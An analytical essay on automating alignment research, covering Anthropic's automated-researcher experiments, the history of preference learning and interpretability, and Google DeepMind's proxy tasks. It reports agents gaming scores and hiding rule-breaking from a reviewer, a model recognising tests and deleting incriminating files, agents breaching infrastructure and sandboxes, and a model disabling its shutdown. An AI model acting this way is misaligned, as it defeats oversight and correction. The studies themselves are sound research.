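The period between AI systems becoming able to do alignment research and the arrival of more powerful models may be short, because the same automation will also help people build those models. Lermen argues in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, and that gains in capabilities will lead to further gains. OpenAI wants to use automated researchers for alignment, but says it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

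*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. By this extrapolation, Claude would be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027, and AI research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This would leave about six months between an AI that can run a research programme and one that hardly needs people. The extrapolation is based on a few months' data and could easily be wrong in either direction.

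A funder who waits also has to recognise when to stop waiting. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, who follows these questions closely, had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. An organisation that planned to start hiring once the acceleration was obvious would have started late.

### Two experiments with automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested directly whether AI agents can do alignment research. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This is a miniature version of people supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

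(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score when trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

A method scores 0 if it does no better than the weak model and 1 if it does as well as training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on data about which chatbot replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

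The agents came up with ideas, wrote the code, ran experiments and analysed the results. People had chosen the problem, assembled the data, decided what to measure and supplied working versions of the older methods. The agents also had far more time than the roughly 110 hours that two people put in when working eight hours a day for a week.

One method, which scored 0.93, was to search the strong model's internal activity for a direction that distinguished true answers from false ones. This is an interpretability technique, but the agents used it to raise a score rather than to explain how the model worked.

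The best method carried over to mathematics and coding, while another carried over to mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had not adapted it well. They also concluded that the agents tended to find ideas that exploited peculiarities of the data and models they were working with.

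*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier papers, proposed training methods and tried them on small models for up to 48 hours. An automatic check rejected any method that damaged a model's general abilities.

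The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the same ten failures. This trial is more relevant to real AI development than the ones on small models, but it provides little evidence about misbehaviour outside those ten failures.

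For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. On average, the agents beat the best human ideas after six hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a person cost $150. But the people had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents tried more than 150 methods for most of the failures and learned from the results. Chen and colleagues therefore think the comparison supports having people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

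Agents in both experiments also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In April, they noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was often right, which made the weak model's supervision unnecessary. They also submitted the same method with different random settings and kept the best result. In August, monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some of the agents hid a rule-breaking step so that an automated reviewer would approve their code. The reviewer was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have shared some of the agents' blind spots, and it is unknown how much cheating it missed.

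### Whether alignment is harder to check

Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good benchmarks. They contrast these with finding information that a model has but does not output, and with supervising AI on work that people cannot easily judge. Neither of these two problems has an agreed score for agents to improve, and both are closer to what people usually mean by foundational alignment research.

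Bowkis and colleagues think the hand-off could go badly wrong on problems like these even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. People's judgement of such research is flawed, so they may miss the agents' mistakes. The agents could then produce a convincing safety assessment for a misaligned system, and a developer might deploy that system in good faith.

A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, gives two reasons why capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can eventually judge a more capable AI by objective results, such as the revenue it brings in, while judging alignment depends on people who may be mistaken. Developers can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but they may not get a second attempt at aligning a system powerful enough to resist correction.

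Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, though he sees many ways to fail. His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (from "minimum viable product"), an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best people. He thinks the world may need one because people alone might not do enough research in time. He worries in particular that people may be unable to evaluate the AI's research, that developers may not devote enough resources to it, and that the AI may be scheming against them.

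Carlsmith would begin with empirical alignment research, because experiments give clearer feedback than conceptual arguments. Progress there could then help with the conceptual problems. The Anthropic experiments fit the first step well. They are less informative about the second, since neither tested whether agents could produce a sound conceptual argument or whether people could recognise one.

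Some alignment research is easier to check than the rest. Researchers can measure whether a training method reduces sycophancy on a benchmark, much as they would measure a gain in coding ability. It is harder to tell whether the model will behave well in a new setting, as Anthropic found when agents altered records in a wider range of workplaces than the blackmail test had covered. Similarly, in mathematical work, software can confirm that a theorem about agents follows from its definitions, but people still have to decide whether the definitions describe real AI systems.

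The volume of research makes this harder. If checking a result takes 5% as long as producing it, checking 20,000 researcher-years of AI work will take 1,000 researcher-years, which is all the time the thousand people in the example have that year. If the work takes longer to check, they will have to check only a sample or rely on other AI systems. Lermen expects oversight to break down at this scale. Better ways to check AI research would therefore make the hand-off much more useful, and people have to develop at least some of them beforehand.

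### Whether companies will give it time and computing power

Paying for the agents is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Twenty thousand researcher-years of 2,000 hours each come to 40 million hours. Those hours would cost $160 million at the August experiment's rate of $4 an hour, or $880 million at the April experiment's rate of $22, which included training models. The higher figure is close to what Chuzeville thought the whole field could use well in 2028. These estimates are rough, because an agent's hour may be worth more or less than a person's, and experiments on the largest models would cost far more.

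Companies also have to be willing to divert computing power from other uses, and outsiders know little about whether they are. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the investigation midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

OpenAI reported that in July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for experiments with its Astra models went to testing safety and security improvements. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because the models might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but increased computing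 for other models offset about 85% of the drop.

This shows that a company can stop some of its most valuable work for safety reasons, but also that computing power freed by a restriction tends to go to other research, so alignment will not receive it by default. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. He would have less reason to ask for this if he expected competition to leave enough time anyway.

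The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that company leaders will matter so much. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, he said that independent researchers can already use the best public models to work on whatever they like, and that they need only one leading company to keep selling access. Lucas Teixeira replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could do it. Thane Ruthenis added that they might stop selling their most capable models because of the danger of misuse. If progress sped up enough, outside researchers who were even 90 days behind could be using a far weaker model.

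Events so far seem closer to what Teixeira and Ruthenis expected. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies now have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and run their AI with vastly more computing power than anyone else can. Independent groups can still automate cheap experiments like those in April and August. For large experiments, they will probably need a company's cooperation or an agreement that reserves computing power for them.

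### Whether the AI systems will need today's work

Wentworth and his critics were commenting on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). Nesov argued that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can be useful, because people can ask future AI systems to continue it. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Partial progress is therefore valuable even if people could not finish the work for decades and AGI is certain to arrive soon. Nesov thought this applied most to the theory of agency and to decision theory, while interpretability and AI control (getting safe use out of models that may be untrustworthy) were more likely to be useful in the short term.

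Nikola Jurkovic agreed that people might start long-term research for AI to finish, but thought this would change their priorities. AI agents would have to pursue the agenda, and they probably wouldn't if company leaders didn't take it seriously. Jurkovic therefore argued that researchers should spend much of their effort making their work credible and explaining how it would help. They should also build the credentials and contacts that would let them supervise AI agents, and delay projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier.

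Charbel-Raphaël, another participant, accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines made long-horizon research about ten times less useful. Theory also takes time away from work on current models and policy. A mistaken agenda could do harm by steering future AI systems in the wrong direction, and researchers who enjoy theory have an obvious motive to believe Nesov. The factor of ten is a personal estimate, like Ord's and Christiano's similar figures for early research in general. If it is right, a theoretical programme deserves funding only if its value before the discount is more than ten times that of the best applied project.

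Other replies were also about trust. One participant objected that the AI doing the research would itself be misaligned, which would make its work on anyone's agenda worthless or harmful. Another thought the best preparation was to have a way to verify that an approach works, along with early evidence about whether it is likely to work. The later experiments support this advice, since agents made rapid progress on whatever people could score and exploited any flaw in the scoring.

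The experiments also tested how much human direction helps, with mixed results. In August, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which counts against Nesov's view. But both groups began by reading the same survey of earlier research, so both were building on human work. The comparison tested who should choose the direction for problems that already had good benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues say it does not test whether human ideas help.

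In April, by contrast, teams did much better when each agent started with a different research direction, improving faster and reaching higher final scores. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The directions helped at least partly by keeping the agents on different approaches.

If that carries over to foundational research, a funder preparing for the hand-off should support many different agendas and take each one far enough to state its central question and a way to measure progress. It does not have to fund them all to completion. In interpretability, for example, labelling a model's features by hand is slow, and agents will probably do it cheaply before long. But someone first has to work out a reliable way for them to tell a good label from a bad one.

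## How long earlier research lines took to become useful

The examples so far are based on a long programme taking four or five years to become usable. Three past lines of research offer a rough check on that figure. Learning from human preferences took almost five and a half years to get from its 2017 experiments to ChatGPT. Mechanistic interpretability took about as long to go from its first systematic articles to being used in a safety audit before a model's release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a mathematical theory of agency its main work in 2013, and eleven years later the theory had not produced a method AI developers could use.

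### Learning from human preferences

It is hard to write a formula for good behaviour, but people can often recognise it when they see it. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind turned this into a training method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and chose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *R* that fitted these choices. It predicted the chance that a person would prefer clip A to clip B as:

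1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*₍A₎ − *R*₍B₎)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%, and if A scores two points more, it is 88%. The robot or game-player then learned by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-2. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the tone of its writing. When trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, it mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article, apparently because the people judging the summaries used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. A year later, a team led by Stiennon trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred its summaries to ones written by humans. In January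 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a set of models trained on human preferences, the default in its paid service for software developers, and it released ChatGPT that November.

The method took four years and seven months to reach a product, and another ten months to reach the general public. Researchers spent part of that time improving it, but they also had to wait for a model worth using it on. GPT-3, the model that OpenAI turned into InstructGPT, did not exist until 2020. Doubling the budget for preference learning in 2017 could have paid for more comparisons, but it could not have bought GPT-3 any earlier. The five years are therefore a poor estimate of *s*, the time taken by research steps that have to follow one another.

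Preference learning also made assistants more useful to customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to pay for the last steps. Research that doesn't lead to a product may move more slowly. A method can also reach a product before it solves the safety problem that motivated it. For example, Anthropic used human preferences in training Claude Opus 4, but the model still resorted to blackmail in tests.

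### Mechanistic interpretability up to 2024

Progress in interpretability is easier to date because its researchers published most of their work in one place. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists this work, starting with the earlier Circuits articles in the online journal Distill.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2020 to April 2021 | Circuits articles |
| December 2021 | A mathematical framework for taking apart transformers, tried on very small models |
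| September 2022 | Toy models that show how a network packs many unrelated concepts into one neuron |
| October 2023 | An SAE extracts features from a language model with a single layer |
| May 2024 | An SAE extracts features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model |

The Circuits articles, by Chris Olah and others then at OpenAI, were about networks that classify images. In one example, a neuron that responded to cars drew on earlier neurons that responded to windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responded most strongly when the windows were at the top and the wheels at the bottom. The articles also described a problem, which was that some neurons responded to several unrelated things. Researchers worked on this problem for the next three years, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were an attempt to solve it.

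Somebody could probably have tried SAEs on language models a year or two earlier. The mathematics behind SAEs was decades old by 2023, and people had already used related methods to find concepts in the numbers that represent words. An independent group also published SAE results on language models a month before Anthropic did. So although each step in this sequence seems to have needed the one before, as the argument from serial depth would predict, even the three and a half years between the first Circuits article and the first SAE on a language model may overstate *s*.

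By May 2024, this line of research had produced a map of millions of features in a commercial model, some of which looked relevant to safety. It had not yet helped anyone decide whether a model was safe to release.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as part of its safety checks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first such audit of a leading language model, as far as the company knew.

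One of the tests consisted of 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, compared with about 11% for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. However, more than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses included a remark that the situation looked like a test. The perfect score could therefore mean that the model had become better behaved, or that it behaved well when it recognised a test.

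The researchers first compared the finished model with a version from early in its alignment training. They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for features that had become more active on the test scenarios. The features that had grown most included ones they labelled as fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussion of AI safety, so internal signs that the scenarios were artificial had become stronger during training.

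Next they tried to weaken those signs and see what the model did. They used fourteen directions in the model's activity. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". To get a direction from a pair, they recorded the model's activity *x* at the end of each prompt and subtracted:

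*v* = *x*₍fictional₎ − *x*₍real₎

While the model worked through a test scenario, the researchers steered against this direction at every word or part of a word, which pushed the model towards treating the scenario as real.

Weakening any of the fourteen directions made the model less likely to remark on being tested. Weakening some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and, for most of the others, in between 0% and 5%. In one scenario, the normal model refused to destroy incriminating files, without mentioning a test. After steering, it did its routine work and then deleted them. As a control, the researchers weakened ten random SAE features, and the model never misbehaved.

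Recognising tests explains part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, and how much depends heavily on the test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the case as one in which Anthropic's tests had stopped measuring alignment and were measuring test recognition instead, but Anthropic's own conclusion is more limited, and the results support it. Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Sonnet 4 on the 100 scenarios. On a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to only a few per cent when the researchers weakened its recognition of tests. On a test involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0%.

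The 8% figure is also not the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, since it deleted the files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act. The directions might also have contained something related to ethical behaviour, although the prompts did not mention good or bad conduct. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and thought that recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles. Even without any intent to deceive, that would make a model look safer in tests than it is in use.

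### How much the long programme contributed

The audit came five and a half years after the first Circuits article, but its most effective tool drew little on that line of research. According to Google DeepMind, the best results came from a steering vector made from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them. Making such a vector only requires subtracting the model's activations on one short prompt from its activations on another. Turner and colleagues had steered GPT-2 this way in 2023 without using an SAE.

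SAEs did contribute at an earlier stage. Anthropic gives two reasons for concentrating on test recognition. One was the SAE comparison between the early and finished models, and the other was that the model talked more and more often about being tested, which anyone reading its responses could have noticed. In a second experiment, where an automated auditor put the model through longer conversations, an SAE feature was also one of two directions that stood out for raising several kinds of bad behaviour at once. It was the feature for fake or suspicious content, and the other direction came from the fictional and real prompts.

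Without sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Anthropic would probably still have suspected a problem and measured it about as well. It would have had less evidence that the model's internal recognition of tests was growing, including where its output did not mention them. This evidence was a real but modest contribution for the field's largest research effort of 2023 and 2024.

A long programme also trains people. Google DeepMind does not count the steering experiment as mechanistic interpretability, because its main result was a change in behaviour rather than an explanation. Yet it thinks interpretability researchers were the right people to run it, since they were used to working with a model's internal activity. They might have learned the same skills from cheaper research, so this benefit does not justify any particular programme. But it does add to the value of the 2020 articles, beyond the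 tools that descend from them.

The audit could not have happened much earlier. Before 2025, researchers had seen only minor examples of models behaving differently because they recognised a test. As with preference learning, part of the delay was the wait for a suitable model.

### SAEs against simpler methods

Earlier in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had looked for a practical task on which SAEs would beat the alternatives. They chose detecting user prompts that asked for something harmful, some of which included jailbreaks, tricks for getting round a model's safety training. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks.

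The simple method was a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal activity *x*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from labelled examples. The SAE detectors worked much the same way, but used a small number of SAE features instead of the raw activity. Smith and colleagues expected this to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidences in the training examples.

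The linear probe outperformed the SAE-based detectors instead. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt of an unfamiliar kind, it gave the harmful one the higher score more than 99.9% of the time. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit its training examples. One with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it received the SAE's reconstruction of the activity instead of the original, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

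SAEs were useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, so SAEs contributed to the linear probe's score. They thought they could probably have found the same flaws by simpler means, given more time.

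Smith and colleagues acknowledge that one task is weak evidence against a general tool, but they could also point to disappointing results in removing knowledge from models and in steering them. Wu and colleagues, who studied steering, found that writing an instruction in the prompt worked better than any method that altered the model's internal activity. The few successes mostly involved simple concepts or fairly artificial settings. Partly because of this record, Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority, but it kept SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour.

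A later experiment suggests why progress on SAEs had been hard to judge. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The result shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the features that produced it, though data from real models may differ from the artificial data.

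Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a model's activations. It now believes it would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks from the start. Some of the delay in this line of research was therefore avoidable, though not necessarily by spending more money.

### MIRI's theory of agency

MIRI wanted to understand how an ideal reasoner would work before anyone built a powerful one. The problems in its 2014 technical agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, included how a system should judge the probability of a mathematical statement it has no time to prove, how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to make a system accept correction. In 2016, MIRI researchers published logical induction, a solution to a version of the first of these problems. They proved that the procedure would end up with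 sensible probabilities, but it needs far too much computation to run in practice.

By its own account, MIRI began focusing on this theory in 2013. From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on a different set of projects, which involved much more engineering. In 2024 it put policy and communications first.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress on the projects from 2017 and said that the organisation's research leaders were looking for more promising paths. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the projects had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort.

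The same newsletter named two pieces of theoretical work as the most interesting research that MIRI had written up that year, so it was not a verdict against the theory of agency. One was Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe the boundary between an agent and its environment. The other was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when no available hypothesis fully describes the world.

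MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) is closer to a verdict on the theory, although it covers alignment research in general. MIRI had become "increasingly pessimistic" that people would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It still supported some technical research. MIRI concluded that research of any kind was unlikely to finish soon enough, but did not declare the theory wrong. Funders of every long-horizon programme take the risk that the research will finish too late.

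MIRI was also a small organisation, with a projected budget of $6.4–7.4 million for 2020, so we can't tell from its record what a much larger effort would have achieved. More money might not have helped much if Soares is right that this kind of work is hard to divide among many people. Because MIRI's policy from 2018 was to keep most of its results private, outsiders know roughly how long it took to give up but little about which ideas it tried or why they failed.

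The theory may still become useful. Nesov's argument for starting research agendas that AI systems can continue applies to it more than to almost any other line of research, but so does the objection that nobody has a good way to check the results.

### Interpretability in investigations since the audit

In 2026, Anthropic's researchers used interpretability to find out why particular models had behaved badly. Much of this work relied on a newer tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity *x* in ordinary words. A second copy had to rebuild the activity from the description alone, giving *x̂*. Training reduced the average error:

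‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The activity is harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out something important, so descriptions tend to become more informative. The finished tools accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

The clearest success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began to answer, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to be treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They had used interpretability to trace the behaviour to a specific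 cause that a developer could fix.

In another investigation, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a rigged tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers tested this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an answer, and found the same thing. These graphs use the kind of features that SAEs find, so the researchers were using the older line of research to check the newer method.

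The descriptions need to be checked because they often contain false statements, such as invented quotations from the text the model is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur at several points in a text. They can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar record for checking claims about what the model "believes".

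Choosing the right feature is also still difficult. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, describes two features that both seem to stand for the colour green. When a model is asked the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changes the answer to red, while suppressing the other has no effect on it. Similarly, in an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, but only one led the model to blackmail someone.

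The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the influential feature from groups of three to five that looked alike. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the text that most strongly activated each feature. It improved to 0.355 when given more information, including which later features each one affected. The gain was small and the test covered ten groups. Six years after the first Circuits article, the model still could not reliably identify the influential feature.

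Anthropic has also used these tools to investigate real incidents where its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Interpretability tools found some evidence that the model's internal state did not fully match those statements, but Anthropic considered these results inconclusive on their own. Its wider investigation, which included a review of training data, found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

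In a separate study on its alignment blog, Anthropic tested whether interpretability tools helped predict how changing a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None of the predictors with these tools did better than one that only read the transcript. This result and the incident suggest that the tools are now useful for finding ideas to investigate, but much less useful for establishing what caused a behaviour or predicting the next one.

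### What three cases can show about delay

The length of the delay depends on where one starts and stops the clock.

| Line of research | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Experiments, June 2017 | InstructGPT as default, January 2022 | 4.6 |
| Preference learning | Experiments, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.4 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | First Circuits article, March 2020 | Sonnet 4.5 audit, September 2025 | 5.5 |
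| SAEs only | Small language model, October 2023 | Sonnet 4.5 audit, September 2025 | 1.9 |
| MIRI's theory of agency | 2013 | No practical use by 2024 | More than 11 |
| MIRI's projects from 2017 | 2017 | Loss of priority, December 2020 | About 4, without success |

The two figures of about five and a half years match partly by coincidence, because each depends on the chosen starting date. Researchers had trained simpler systems on people's comparisons since about 2011, and counting from then would make the figure for preference learning eleven years. For interpretability, someone who thinks the steering vector contributed most to the audit could count from 2023 and get about two years.

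The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Preference learning and interpretability are well known because they turned out to be useful. Most lines of research that fail have no clear date of failure, because people stop publishing, move to other projects or describe the old work as preparation for the new. MIRI is unusual in having announced that it was disappointed with its research.

Leaving out little-known failures makes research look faster and less risky than it is. Suppose ten programmes begin in the same year. Three become useful after five years, two after twelve, and five never do. A new programme of the same kind then has only a 30% chance of becoming useful within five years. But someone who looks back after eight years will find three successes that each took five years, and may conclude that such programmes take five years.

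Three cases are too few to estimate how often long research programmes produce something useful. Even if they were a random sample, which they are not, two successes out of three would mean the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 99%. This rate affects the earlier comparison between long and short projects, in which a programme with an 80% chance of finishing before AGI had to be 1.25 times as valuable as work that is useful immediately. If the programme also has only a 50% chance of producing anything useful, its overall chance of success falls to 40%, and it has to be 2.5 times as valuable. Short projects can fail too, which reduces that multiple, but nobody has comparable figures for them.

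The cases are better evidence about what causes delay than about its average length. In both successes, researchers had to wait for models that could use the method or that showed the problem. That part of the delay should shrink if AI is now improving faster. Within interpretability, new tools are already being put to use much sooner. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Opus 4.6 before publishing the method. But they were building on years of earlier work and had the model in-house, and a group starting a new theory of agency would have neither advantage.

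## Why interpretability teams moved to shorter-term work

Mechanistic interpretability took five and a half years to get from its first articles to a safety audit. In April 2025, five months before that audit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he thought the field would need another five to ten years to reach its main goal. He worried that it would not have that long, because understanding AI models was in a race with making them more powerful, and he urged AI companies to put more people and money into the research. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both turned away from the long-term programme aimed at that goal.

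### Amodei's case for investing at once

Amodei wanted a test, like an MRI scan, that would show whether a model tended to deceive people or seek power, and where jailbreaks could get past its safety training. Developers would scan a model, train it, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked. He thought ordinary tests were unreliable for this purpose because a deceptive model could deceive its testers. He also expected commercial benefits in areas such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions.

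Recent results had made Amodei optimistic. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had begun to trace how features act on one another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. In a separate exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of the total.

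Amodei would "bet strongly" that the scan would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the scan would come at least three years after the AI. He hoped that limits on chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. Even two extra years would not be enough if such AI arrived in 2027 and the scan in 2030.

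Amodei answered that partial progress also helps, since each advance lets developers find more problems. Anthropic had therefore set itself the nearer goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That year is a few weeks away, and the goal still looks distant. Anthropic's tools have helped explain particular failures but have not yet proved useful for predicting new ones.

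The essay is a good argument for spending more on interpretability, but it doesn't settle which kind to fund. Someone who accepts Amodei's dates could reasonably conclude that companies should fund work that will be ready in two years instead of a ten-year project.

### Google DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering

On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own, and saw several obstacles that more effort might not remove. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts often compensated, which hid what the first part did. Newer models also wrote long chains of reasoning and used outside tools, so a complete account of their behaviour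 would have to cover far more than a single pass through the network.

The team did not rule out that reverse-engineering would eventually work, and wanted some people to continue with it. Its advice was about what an additional researcher should work on, and it rested on two beliefs. The first was that research should pay off within about ten years, and preferably within two to five, because people can do most to influence the outcome if AGI arrives early. The second was that research moves faster when it gets regular feedback. Google DeepMind thought this would be true even if AGI were twenty years away, since long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. It considered either belief alone enough to justify much of its new approach.

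Google DeepMind is most worried about future models, which nobody can study yet. Its researchers therefore choose a goal for those models and look for a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal.

| Goal for future models | Proxy task on today's models |
|---|---|
| Discover a powerful system's hidden goals | Train a model to have a secret goal, then see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it |
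| Stop models behaving differently when tested | Take a model that already does this and suppress the behaviour |
| Detect deception | Catch a model lying about something it has done, such as faking the results of a test |
| Control what a model learns from flawed data | Put a misleading cue in every training example, then stop the model learning it without changing the data |

A proxy task is useful only if success would make researchers more confident of reaching the real goal. SAE reconstruction error failed this test because nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might get an excellent score but miss every lie told without such a statement. In the best-known version of the hidden-goal exercise, the researchers had access to the training data, which included obviously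 suspicious documents, so part of the task was a clever text search. That method might not work on a real model whose goal nobody had planted.

Google DeepMind advises researchers to try prompting, reading a model's written reasoning and simple steering before anything more elaborate. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction came first, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network. The explanation may not apply to every model, since a later study by another group found that some of OpenAI's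 coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

The team still lets researchers follow their curiosity without a proxy task, but it aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who have no proxy task by then may extend the period once.

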